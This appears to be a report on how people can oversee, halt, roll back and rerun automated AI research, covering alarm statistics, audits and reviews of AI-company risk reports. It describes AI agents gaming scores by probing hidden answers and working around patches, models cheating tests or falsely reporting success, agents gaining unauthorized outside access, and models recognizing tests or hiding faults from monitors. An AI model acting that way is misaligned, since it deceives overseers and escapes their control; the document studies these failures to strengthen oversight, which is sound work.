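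Written reviews by other agents left the spread of the agents' answers almost unchanged. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, their answers converged within some groups of methods, but mostly by imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agents in a rerun should therefore submit their answers before they see anyone else's.

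### Making the runs less alike

Using different models can reduce shared causes, but choosing models from different companies is not enough. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their written answers in pairs. Two texts that follow similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. On separate benchmarks, correlated failure beyond chance was about 48% lower for the pairs with the least similar patterns than for the pairs with the most similar ones. Differences in what the answers meant did not show this relationship. A company could use such a test to choose models for its reruns, although even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance predicts.

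Changing the prompt does much less for tasks with one correct answer. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. The figures were 27% and 24% when all the programs came from one model, and varying the prompting strategy made almost no difference.

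People can also require different data and measures. In the invented case, a second reasoning test whose answers come from other web pages would be a better check than ten more runs on the first test. Someone who does not understand the research can require this, though finding a suitable test may take an expert.

People can also give each agent a different starting point. Wen and colleagues found that agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, while agents with distinct directions kept exploring different ones and got better results. In a later experiment, Anthropic found that different human directions made agents' early methods more varied but did not improve their final scores. The variety is still useful in a rerun, because the aim is to avoid repeating the same mistake.

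All this takes computing power and staff time. Wen and colleagues' nine agents cost about $18,000 over five days. If the program that delivers 500 results a week repeated each result twice with the same computing power, it would deliver only 167. If it repeated only the most heavily used 5% twice, it would deliver about 455. Using outside models may also require a company to show unpublished research to a competitor.

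### Reading the outcomes

If two runs reach opposite conclusions on a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong or the question has more than one defensible answer. A person can see that the conclusions differ without following either argument, so disagreement could trigger a halt.

Suppose the company repeats all 500 results twice, with yes-or-no answers and the error rates used above. About 97 results will be contested, meaning that the three answers don't all match, and the original will be wrong in about 35 of them. The other 403 will have three matching answers, and about 15 of those results will be wrong. The original is therefore wrong for 36% of contested results and about 4% of uncontested ones. Reviewers should start with the contested results, which would take them two weeks at 50 results a week.

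The next step is to find out why the answers differ. In Gao and Xiao's data, the choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variation in the volume results. A manager who knows no statistics could sort the answers by that choice and ask which measure the company cares about. If no such choice explains the difference, an error in one of the runs becomes more likely.

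A majority vote can discard the correct answer. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, and in 83% of those cases another model had the right answer. Flagging questions where any model disagreed with the best one would have caught most of its errors, even though the majority vote was less accurate than that model. It would also raise false alarms, because at least one of 15 models will often disagree with a correct answer.

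Agreement between runs deserves more weight when they used different models, data and measures. If they all used the same test, their agreement gives no evidence that the test was sound. For life-critical software, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates required.

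### When the older model is too weak

A company that distrusts its newest model may want an older one to redo the work, but the older model may not be capable of it. Suppose people are 90% confident in a result, and the older model would reach it 30% of the time if the result is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. If the older model reaches the same result, their confidence should rise to 98%. If it does not, their confidence should fall only to 87%. Three failures would lower it only to 78%, assuming the attempts were independent.

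These numbers depend on how capable the older model is, which the company can estimate by testing it on questions of similar difficulty whose answers are known. If it usually fails on those, its failure on the disputed question is little evidence either way.

An early checkpoint also leaves the model with more work to redo. If a result depends on eight earlier steps and the model has an 80% chance of completing each, the model will complete all eight only about 17% of the time. People can raise that chance by supplying the steps they have already verified by other means.

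They can also give the older model an easier task. It may be able to run a finished training method on a different test even if it could not invent a new one. Asking it to grade the newer model's reasoning is riskier. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it would get wrong.

The company could instead restore Sunday's data and findings but have the current model redo the work. This removes the influence of Monday's report and avoids relying on an earlier checkpoint that may not be capable enough, but any flaw in the current model's weights remains. A capable model from another developer is a better choice if one is available. If not, the company can quarantine the result until it has a model that can redo the work and differs enough from the suspect model.

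## Knowing when to halt work one cannot follow

Before a company halts its research program, rolls it back or reruns part of it, someone has to suspect that something is wrong. Overseers who cannot follow the research have to form that suspicion without judging the results. They can do so without knowing what the error is, if some observable sign is more common in programs with an error serious enough to justify a halt than in programs without one.

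### How strong an alarm has to be

Suppose overseers think a program has a probability *p* of being bad. An alarm goes off in a fraction *h* of bad programs (its hit rate) and a fraction *f* of good ones (its false-alarm rate). Halting a program causes a loss *C* whether the program is good or bad. If it is bad, halting also averts a larger loss *L*.

Before the alarm, the odds that the program is bad are *p*/(1 − *p*). By Bayes' rule, the alarm multiplies these odds by *h*/*f*. A halt pays on average when the probability that the program is bad is above *C*/*L*, which corresponds to odds of *C*/(*L* − *C*). Halting on the alarm therefore pays when

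*h*/*f* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *C*/(*L* − *C*).

If *p* is 2% and a halt prevents 20 times as much loss as it causes, the right-hand side is 49 × 1/19, or about 2.6. To justify a halt, the alarm has to be only about 2.6 times as common in bad programs as in good ones.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 programs are bad, and an alarm goes off in 50% of bad programs and 10% of good ones. It then goes off in 10 bad programs and 98 good ones. Halting all 108 loses 108*C* and averts losses of 10 × 20*C* = 200*C*, so the policy is worthwhile even though 91% of the halts interrupt good programs. The absence of an alarm is only mildly reassuring, since 10 of the remaining 892 programs are bad, or 1.1% compared with 2% overall.

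An alarm is worthless if it is as likely to go off in a good program as in a bad one (*h* = *f*). The probability that the program is bad is still 2% after the alarm, and a halt requires more than 5%. Even an alarm that goes off in every bad program is worthless if it also goes off in every good one.

The table gives the ratio *h*/*f* that an alarm has to exceed for other values.

| Loss averted | If 1% of programs are bad | If 2% are bad | If 5% are bad |
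|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the cost of halting | 24.8 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 times | 11.0 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 20 times | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 50 times | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If the ratio is below 1, the measure is worth taking even without an alarm. The same rule applies to measures less disruptive than a halt, so a weak warning sign can justify quarantining one dataset even when it would not justify stopping the whole program.

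Overseers can also combine signs. If two signs are each twice as common in bad programs as in good ones, and occur independently within each group, seeing both gives a ratio of 4, which is enough in the main example. If both signs depend on the same monitoring software, the second may add almost nothing.

### The arrhythmia trial

Doctors once stopped a treatment on this kind of evidence, without knowing why it was harmful. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, which can develop into a fatal rhythm. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats seemed likely to save lives, and in 1985 the US Food and Drug Administration approved one of them, flecainide, for a related rhythm disorder. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the beats prevented sudden death. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*,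 a review of heart-drug trials, describes how the investigators assigned patients to flecainide, encainide, moricizine or a placebo.

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but an interim analysis in 1989 showed that more patients were dying on flecainide and encainide than on the placebo. In the investigators' first report, 56 of the 730 patients taking the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 in the matching placebo group. The trial immediately stopped using both drugs and continued with moricizine. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that this part also ended early, in 1992, after more deaths and cardiac arrests among patients taking the drug.

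The extra beats were a proxy that improved even as deaths increased. Because the investigators were also counting deaths, they could stop giving the drugs before anyone had explained why patients were dying.

Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Howick takes it to show that statistical evidence deserves more trust than reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that the drug companies' financial interests had badly biased the research, so the case is not enough to rank one kind of evidence above the other. If Holman is right, the case is more like automated research than it first appears, because the party that produces reassuring evidence in automated research may also gain from its acceptance.

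### Looking more than once

Large clinical trials usually have a data monitoring board of independent physicians and statisticians. The doctors treating the patients do not know who is taking which drug, but the board compares the treatment groups at intervals and recommends whether to continue. It uses a stopping boundary, a rule written beforehand that sets how large the difference must be at each comparison to justify stopping.

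Without such a rule, frequent checks produce false alarms. Suppose a drug has no effect and the board would stop the trial for any difference that chance produces only 5% of the time. One check gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, and five checks give about 14%. Five independent checks would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but the real figure is lower because each check includes all the earlier data. With 50 checks the chance is about 32%, so an overseer who checks a dashboard every week for a year has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing a "significant" problem in a sound program.

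Statisticians compensate by demanding stronger evidence at each look. For five looks, Pocock's boundary uses a threshold of about 1.6% every time. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts at about 0.0005% and rises to about 4% at the last look, so only a very large difference stops a trial early. Both keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%. Overseers of a research program can use the same method by deciding in advance how often to look and what would make them halt. The *h* and *f* in the rule then refer to the whole schedule of looks, since extra looks raise both.

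The method worked because there was an outcome to count, which they often lack. A death is hard to misclassify, enough deaths occurred within two years to reveal the harm, and the placebo group showed how many to expect without treatment. Research on training data has a slower equivalent, the performance of a finished model on fresh tests. In alignment research, the outcome that matters may be how a more capable future model behaves when it has a chance to do serious harm, which nobody can count yet. Researchers instead measure how current models behave in tests, which is like counting heartbeats instead of deaths.

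### Planted errors

A company can plant errors to measure how many defects its reviewers recognize, and it can test the rest of its oversight in the same way. Chan and colleagues propose a demanding version called oversight red-teaming. The company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate test results, then records the percentage of these actions that its normal oversight detects. The exercise takes place in a sealed copy of the research environment. They caution that the copy may be unrealistic and that the exercise does not measure how often agents would attempt sabotage unprompted.

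A low catch rate is a reason to pause, even though it doesn't directly measure the quality of the research, because it means the other alarms would probably not go off in a bad program.

Overseers can also use planted errors to estimate roughly how many real ones remain. Suppose they plant 20 errors in a batch of results, and reviewers catch 12 of them along with 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the reviewers found 60% of them, so the batch contained about 50 and 20 remain. If real errors are half as easy to catch, the batch contained about 100 and 70 remain. The catch rate is also uncertain with so few planted errors, since catching 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 81%.

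In the hypothetical case of the faulty filter, someone could secretly add a page of test answers to a dataset and see whether anyone reports it. This person would not need to understand the filter, but would need to know that test answers can leak. They must also record the planted error and remove it before other agents build on it.

### Defects that surface late

Chan and colleagues also propose that companies check what oversight has missed by taking a random sample of code changes, data analyses and training logs. For each item, the company would record whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, and when any defect was found. A defect found after the work is in use has passed every earlier check, so similar defects may have passed too.

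On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts and that the search missed some. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

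Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence, but a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the company already knew what these four looked like.

Counts of late defects are easy to misread because defects in recent work have had less time to surface. Suppose half of all defects surface within three months, half of the remainder in the next three, and so on. If a batch of results has five known defects after a year, there are probably no more to come, but if it has five after one month, there are probably about 24 in total. Overseers should therefore compare batches at the same age, even though this delays any warning.

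A low count may also mean that the checks are poor. Chan and colleagues note that a company's quality checks may catch human errors better than AI errors, and that counts of deliberate subversion could be well below the true number if AI systems try to avoid detection.

### Disagreements, failed predictions and surprising successes

Disagreement between reruns can warn overseers of problems across a whole program if they track how often it occurs. In the earlier example, each run was wrong 10% of the time and three runs disagreed on about 19% of results. If each run's error rate doubled and the same proportion of errors still came from a shared cause, the runs would disagree on about 36% of results, an increase overseers would notice.

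But suppose only the shared cause becomes more common, affecting 13% of results instead of 3%. The error rate almost doubles, to 19%. Runs that make the same mistake agree with each other, so the share of contested results falls slightly, to about 17%, and the alarm would indicate a small improvement.

Failed predictions are harder to explain away. Before each experiment, agents could state what they expect it to show and how confident they are. If they make 100 independent predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 should come true, and the chance that 70 or fewer do is about 1%. An overseer can count the failures without understanding the experiments. Someone other than the agents should choose what they predict, because the agents could protect their record by predicting only easy things. A separate model could supply forecasts for comparison. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI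 systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

In the invented case, a useful prediction would be that a large model trained on the filtered data will gain two points on a test it has never seen. The company would find out that this prediction was wrong only after training the model.

A result that looks too good for the effort behind it is a weaker sign. Leaked answers and broken tests often produce sudden jumps in scores, but so do real discoveries, such as Claude's 52-fold speedup of training code. The faulty filter's two-point gain was ordinary and would not have looked suspicious. Surprising success is a good reason to quarantine a result until someone repeats it on fresh data, which takes little effort, but it is not enough to justify stopping the program.

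### Comprehension audits

A loss of human understanding can also trigger a halt. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has written a guide to the steps by which companies adopt AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that he puts Anthropic at a step where people manage agents by exception, intervening only when something appears to need it. They point out that nothing at this step verifies that people understand the work. To remedy this, they propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research.

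An audit covers a contribution, which can be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

The auditors need specialist technical knowledge and onboarding like that of new technical staff. They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases. They select some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as transcripts in which nobody questioned the agents' actions. They study the work before telling the contributors about the audit, and give them too little notice to learn what they should already have known.

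The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyze it or write answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after the work was approved, because the auditors want to know what people understood at the time. The auditors may also use AI, but they have to rely on their own understanding to conduct the meeting.

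Each important aspect of the work must have at least one contributor who can answer for it. The audit requires a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behavior and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally knows. Without that exception, almost every contribution would fail, since nobody fully understands large neural networks.

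| Outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Pass | Work continues, perhaps with optional recommendations. |
| Conditional pass | A manager must correct a gap in a noncritical area by a deadline, and the auditors check the correction. |
| Failure | Contributors pause development, and the company pauses any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until they fix the problem. |
| Unable to assess | The same restrictions as a failure apply until the meeting takes place. |
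| Repeated failures, or failure in a critical system | The responsible unit loses its authority to release, rolls back the affected releases and adds safeguards. |

One critical gap in understanding is enough to fail the audit. The company can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, which should reduce the temptation to cheat. The prospect of an audit may itself help. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully.

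Random audits find widespread problems quickly. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits, so auditors rely more on warning signs to choose what to examine.

The researcher in the invented case, who read one line about the filter in a daily summary, would do badly in an audit. Auditors would ask how the filter recognizes near-duplicates and what anyone did to check for leaked answers. If nobody responsible could tell them, the contribution would fail the audit and models trained on the filtered data would stay unreleased, even though the auditors hadn't found the bug.

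An audit is useful as an alarm only if people understand bad work less often than good work. This is plausible, and Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. But no frontier AI company has tried the audits, so nobody knows their hit rate or false-alarm rate. If agents' research became too difficult for any contributor to pass an audit, both rates would be 100%, and a failed audit would not indicate whether the work was sound. Bodkin and colleagues would halt such work anyway, because they consider approval without comprehension meaningless and want human oversight until a company can make a strong safety case for doing without it.

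Another weakness is that the auditors may not be independent. AI companies currently admit outside evaluators voluntarily, so an auditor who fails too many contributions may lose access. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection is mandatory audits by auditors the company does not choose.

### Declining review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that review is already weakening. They compared proposed code changes in open-source AI projects at 224 organizations between the first quarter of 2024 and the three quarters from late 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of changes showed traces of AI use, and the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024.

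A second person reviewed around 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and that share held steady. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes made with AI, though the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate for changes made with AI and to 46% for the others. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

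The growth in code may explain most of the drop in comments. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before while the amount of code rose by 183%, comments per line would fall to 35% of the earlier rate. Reviewers may be working as hard as ever but giving each line about a third of the attention. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies, where outsiders cannot count review comments. A company could count them internally, and Chan and colleagues suggest software that records how much of their time researchers spend reviewing AI output. They would be especially concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common.

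### Keeping the ability to check

When people halt work because they distrust their AI reviewers, they have to check it without those reviewers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows why they may be unprepared to do so. It models an organization that uses an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. The better the checker, the less additional human skill reduces errors while the checker is working, so the organization spends less on maintaining that skill.

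In one numerical illustration, an organization with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for an organization with a weaker one. When the checkers first fail, the first organization detects only 21.5% of errors and the second detects 75.0%. The gap narrows to six points within ten periods as the first organization rebuilds its skills, but the errors it misses in the meantime may already have spread.

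The numbers are invented, but similar declines do occur. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before they began using it and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could also explain the decline.

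Training people after the checker fails may be too slow. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, an organization must start with about 37% more skill than it needs to avoid falling short before the training takes effect. Some industries require regular practice for this reason. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active license. An AI company could similarly have researchers regularly check some results without AI.

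People who have lost skill can also raise alarms on weaker evidence. In Gan and Gan's illustration, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. The additional alarms flag another 29.1% of bad programs and another 15% of good ones, a ratio of about 1.9. If 2% of programs are bad, the halting rule justifies acting on these additional alarms only when halting a bad program prevents losses more than about 26 times as large as those the halt causes, so 20 times would not be enough.

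### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026 METR repeatedly examined whether Anthropic's own evidence would reveal a dangerous problem. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that catastrophic risk was very low. But METR pointed to minor misaligned behaviors that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there were others nobody had detected. It also thought the assessment might be less reliable because the model could sometimes tell it was being tested.

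In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

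The October review covered misalignment in Anthropic's models as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

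In the terms of the halting rule, METR accepted that *p* was low but doubted that *h* was high. This is a reasonable basis for letting work continue while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. It becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, because *p* may rise without triggering more alarms.

Setting a trigger in advance did not settle the matter either. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research and development. In November, after an examination with much greater access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed it. A threshold is little use as a trigger if people are still unsure nearly four months later whether a model has crossed it. One researcher in a survey cited by Bodkin and colleagues saw a problem with more concrete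 thresholds too, arguing that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk people worry about.

### Whether crude signs will keep working

There is a good case that crude signs are enough for now, because the ratio they need is modest and today's AI systems are not very good at hiding what they do. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the systems' written reasoning and activity logs. In one case at OpenAI, an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. Acting on existing signs would also help, since people sometimes notice real signs and override them, as OpenAI did with its testers' unease about GPT-4o.

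The opposing argument is that optimizing for approval removes the signs people rely on. If a company keeps the agents whose work passes review and retrains or discards the rest, the bad agents that remain are mostly those whose faults do not show, whether or not they intend to deceive anyone.

This can happen quickly with the earlier alarm, which had a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose half of the bad agents have visible faults and set it off 90% of the time, while the other half have hidden faults and set it off 10% of the time, the same rate as good agents. If the company removes every agent that sets off the alarm, it gets rid of half the bad agents, but nine-tenths of the bad agents that remain have hidden faults. The alarm's hit rate therefore falls to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%, and the ratio *h*/*f* drops from 5 to 1.8 after one round of selection. Because bad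 agents are now rarer, the ratio needed to justify a halt also rises, from 2.6 to about 4.6.

Both sides can therefore be right at different times. A sign works until someone selects or trains agents on it, and people may then keep trusting it because it used to work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation of its own assessment: models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

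The practical response is to reserve some signs for deciding when to halt and never use those signs to train or select agents. Companies can keep planted errors secret and have a separate group write the fresh tests used for predictions, and auditors can keep their questions private. Rein adds that companies should protect the systems that record and display agents' activity as carefully as other critical security systems, since an agent that can alter its own logs can remove the evidence before anyone sees it.

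## Wrong results that halting and rollback do not catch

A company can halt promptly, keep complete checkpoints and rerun its most important work, and still have wrong results. An error survives these measures if it gives no sign, recurs in every rerun, predates the checkpoint, or has already led people to act. Sabotage by agents would make such errors more common, but they also arise when nobody intends harm.

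### Four ways an error escapes

Some errors go unnoticed because the check meant to catch them is too coarse. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for training methods that would fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small models. They rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. One check used 200 prompts to measure how well a model followed precise instructions. The best method for each of the ten problems lowered the score on this check, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten methods still passed, because with so few prompts the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

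Chance could explain any one of these drops, but if the methods had no effect, the probability of all ten scores falling would be about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). The true figure is somewhat higher because all ten cases used the same prompts. An alarm that checks each method separately would never go off, so only someone who compared the ten results would see the pattern. Using four times as many prompts would halve the smallest drop the check can detect.

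Other errors recur in every rerun because they come from the task rather than the agents. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which Claude agents had to gather evidence for a blog post while a language model scored their drafts. The agents noticed that the same draft could score 3.0 once and 5.75 another time, so they resubmitted identical drafts and waited for a lucky score. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The team repeated the run with a different Claude model, a different number of agents and 16 hours instead of six, and the new agents did the same thing. Both groups also chose the same main piece of evidence, the share of one software project's code changes that Claude had written. Anyone who compared only the two posts could have mistaken this agreement for independent confirmation.

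An error can also predate every checkpoint. Wen and colleagues' April 2026 study of nine Claude agents used a test in which a model had to judge whether proposed answers to mathematics problems were correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and told its model to always choose that answer. This flaw was in the test before any agent started work, so rolling back to the earliest checkpoint would not have removed it. Methods that exploited such patterns even did well on a second set of problems from a different source.

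Finally, a correction can come too late. If a company concludes from flawed safety research that its next model is safe, it may release that model and use it to develop the one after. When someone finds the flaw, the company can withdraw the model and discard its research, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. Similarly, stopping the arrhythmia trial protected later patients but could not help those who had already died.

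### Safety research without ill intent

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that automated alignment research could give a company this kind of false assurance. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming, and ask how the estimate could still be wrong.

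The argument starts with tasks that people judge badly. Many tasks without exact criteria are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, and because people tend to make the same mistake, asking more people does not help.

A safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this difficult kind. One is judging how much proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, reveal about the next model. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a weakness.

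Human scientists make such mistakes too. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light waves traveled through a substance called the ether. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because people could test its claims and try again. In alignment, the first clear evidence of such a mistake may be harm done by a model the company has already deployed.

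Automation makes the remaining errors harder to find. Training on human feedback rewards whatever reviewers approve, so the errors left are mostly ones that reviewers miss. The same happens when a company keeps only the agents that pass review.

Agents' work can be less reliable than people's after review, even if agents make fewer mistakes, when reviewers catch a smaller share of those mistakes. Suppose people produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 of the errors. That leaves 40 errors in 940 results, or 4.3%. If agents produce 1,000 results with 60 errors and reviewers catch 12, that leaves 48 errors in 988 results, or 4.9%.

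Agents may also make mistakes that people would not. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test could infer that it is being evaluated. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not look for it. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they may spot a test by features that no reviewer would think to check. Later, agents may propose safety methods whose justification people cannot follow.

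Agents may eventually design the metrics as well as optimize for them, and a flaw in one metric would then affect all the research that relies on it. In another of Arcadia Impact's runs, however, the agents quickly reached the top of the official metric's scale, designed harder metrics and ended with a correct and useful result. Arcadia Impact considers this by far the best of the three runs it describes, although the agents' reports became increasingly hard to understand.

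### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can combine their evidence badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that the current agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. The people adding up the evidence do not know that all ten papers depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, the persona selection model. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

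As an invented example, suppose people initially put the chance that the model is scheming at 20%. If the theory is right, each study gives a favorable result 90% of the time when the model is not scheming and 30% of the time when it is. Each favorable result then divides the odds of scheming by three, so ten of them divide the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The odds fall from 1:4 to about 1:236,000.

We can now add a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case each study gives a favorable result 90% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of ten favorable papers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the model is not scheming. If it is scheming, the chance is 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5%. The ten papers together therefore divide the odds of scheming by only 10, and the chance of scheming is 1 in 41.

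| Favorable papers | Chance of scheming if the theory is certainly right | Chance of scheming if the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

More papers of the same kind cannot bring the chance below about 2.4%, just as more reruns do not help when they all use the same flawed test. A single favorable paper that did not depend on the theory would lower the chance to 0.8%.

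Halting and rolling back do nothing about this error. Each paper's experiments are sound, so reruns would confirm them, and people were probably using the theory before the oldest checkpoint. A provenance record would help only if it listed the theory as an input to each paper, and agents may not think to list an assumption everyone shares.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using methods from safety engineering to map which pieces of evidence depend on each other. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check more easily. Having an agent pick out the most important existing papers would reduce the work too, but people would have to trust its choice. Training agents to do any of this reliably remains an open problem.

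The argument is hard to test because errors that reviewers miss do not appear in any count of errors. Bowkis and colleagues point to known failures. On coding tasks with no possible solution, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But people caught those failures, and the worry is about errors that people miss. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI output without telling them, to see whether they find the flaws. Its author now thinks that most of the plan would not work in its current form.

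### Anthropic's nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic tried automated alignment research on a problem chosen because it has a single, objective measure of success. In this problem, a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). In the main task, a small model judged which of two chat responses was better, and a larger model learned from those judgments.

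The score is the "performance gap recovered". It is 0 if the larger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the larger model would reach 80% with correct labels, it scores 0.75 if it reaches 75%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. Each copy had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that scored its predictions.

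The methods did less well on other tasks. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics and lowered coding performance. The method tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, made no clear difference, but it may not have been the best one. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 78% of the gap, so the trial does not show how the 97% method would do. Wen and colleagues also suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was too crude.

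The agents gamed the score in four ways, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- They exploited patterns in the tests, such as the common answers in mathematics.
- They trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
- They worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.
- In the coding task, where a model had to judge whether programs were correct, they ran the programs and read off the answer.

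Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found ways around the patches. Limiting how often agents could ask for a score stopped these tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, because under looser limits the agents used their submissions more carefully. The 97% is therefore the best of many attempts on a test that agents could consult as often as they liked, and the results on new tasks are better evidence of what the methods can do.

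### The August follow-up

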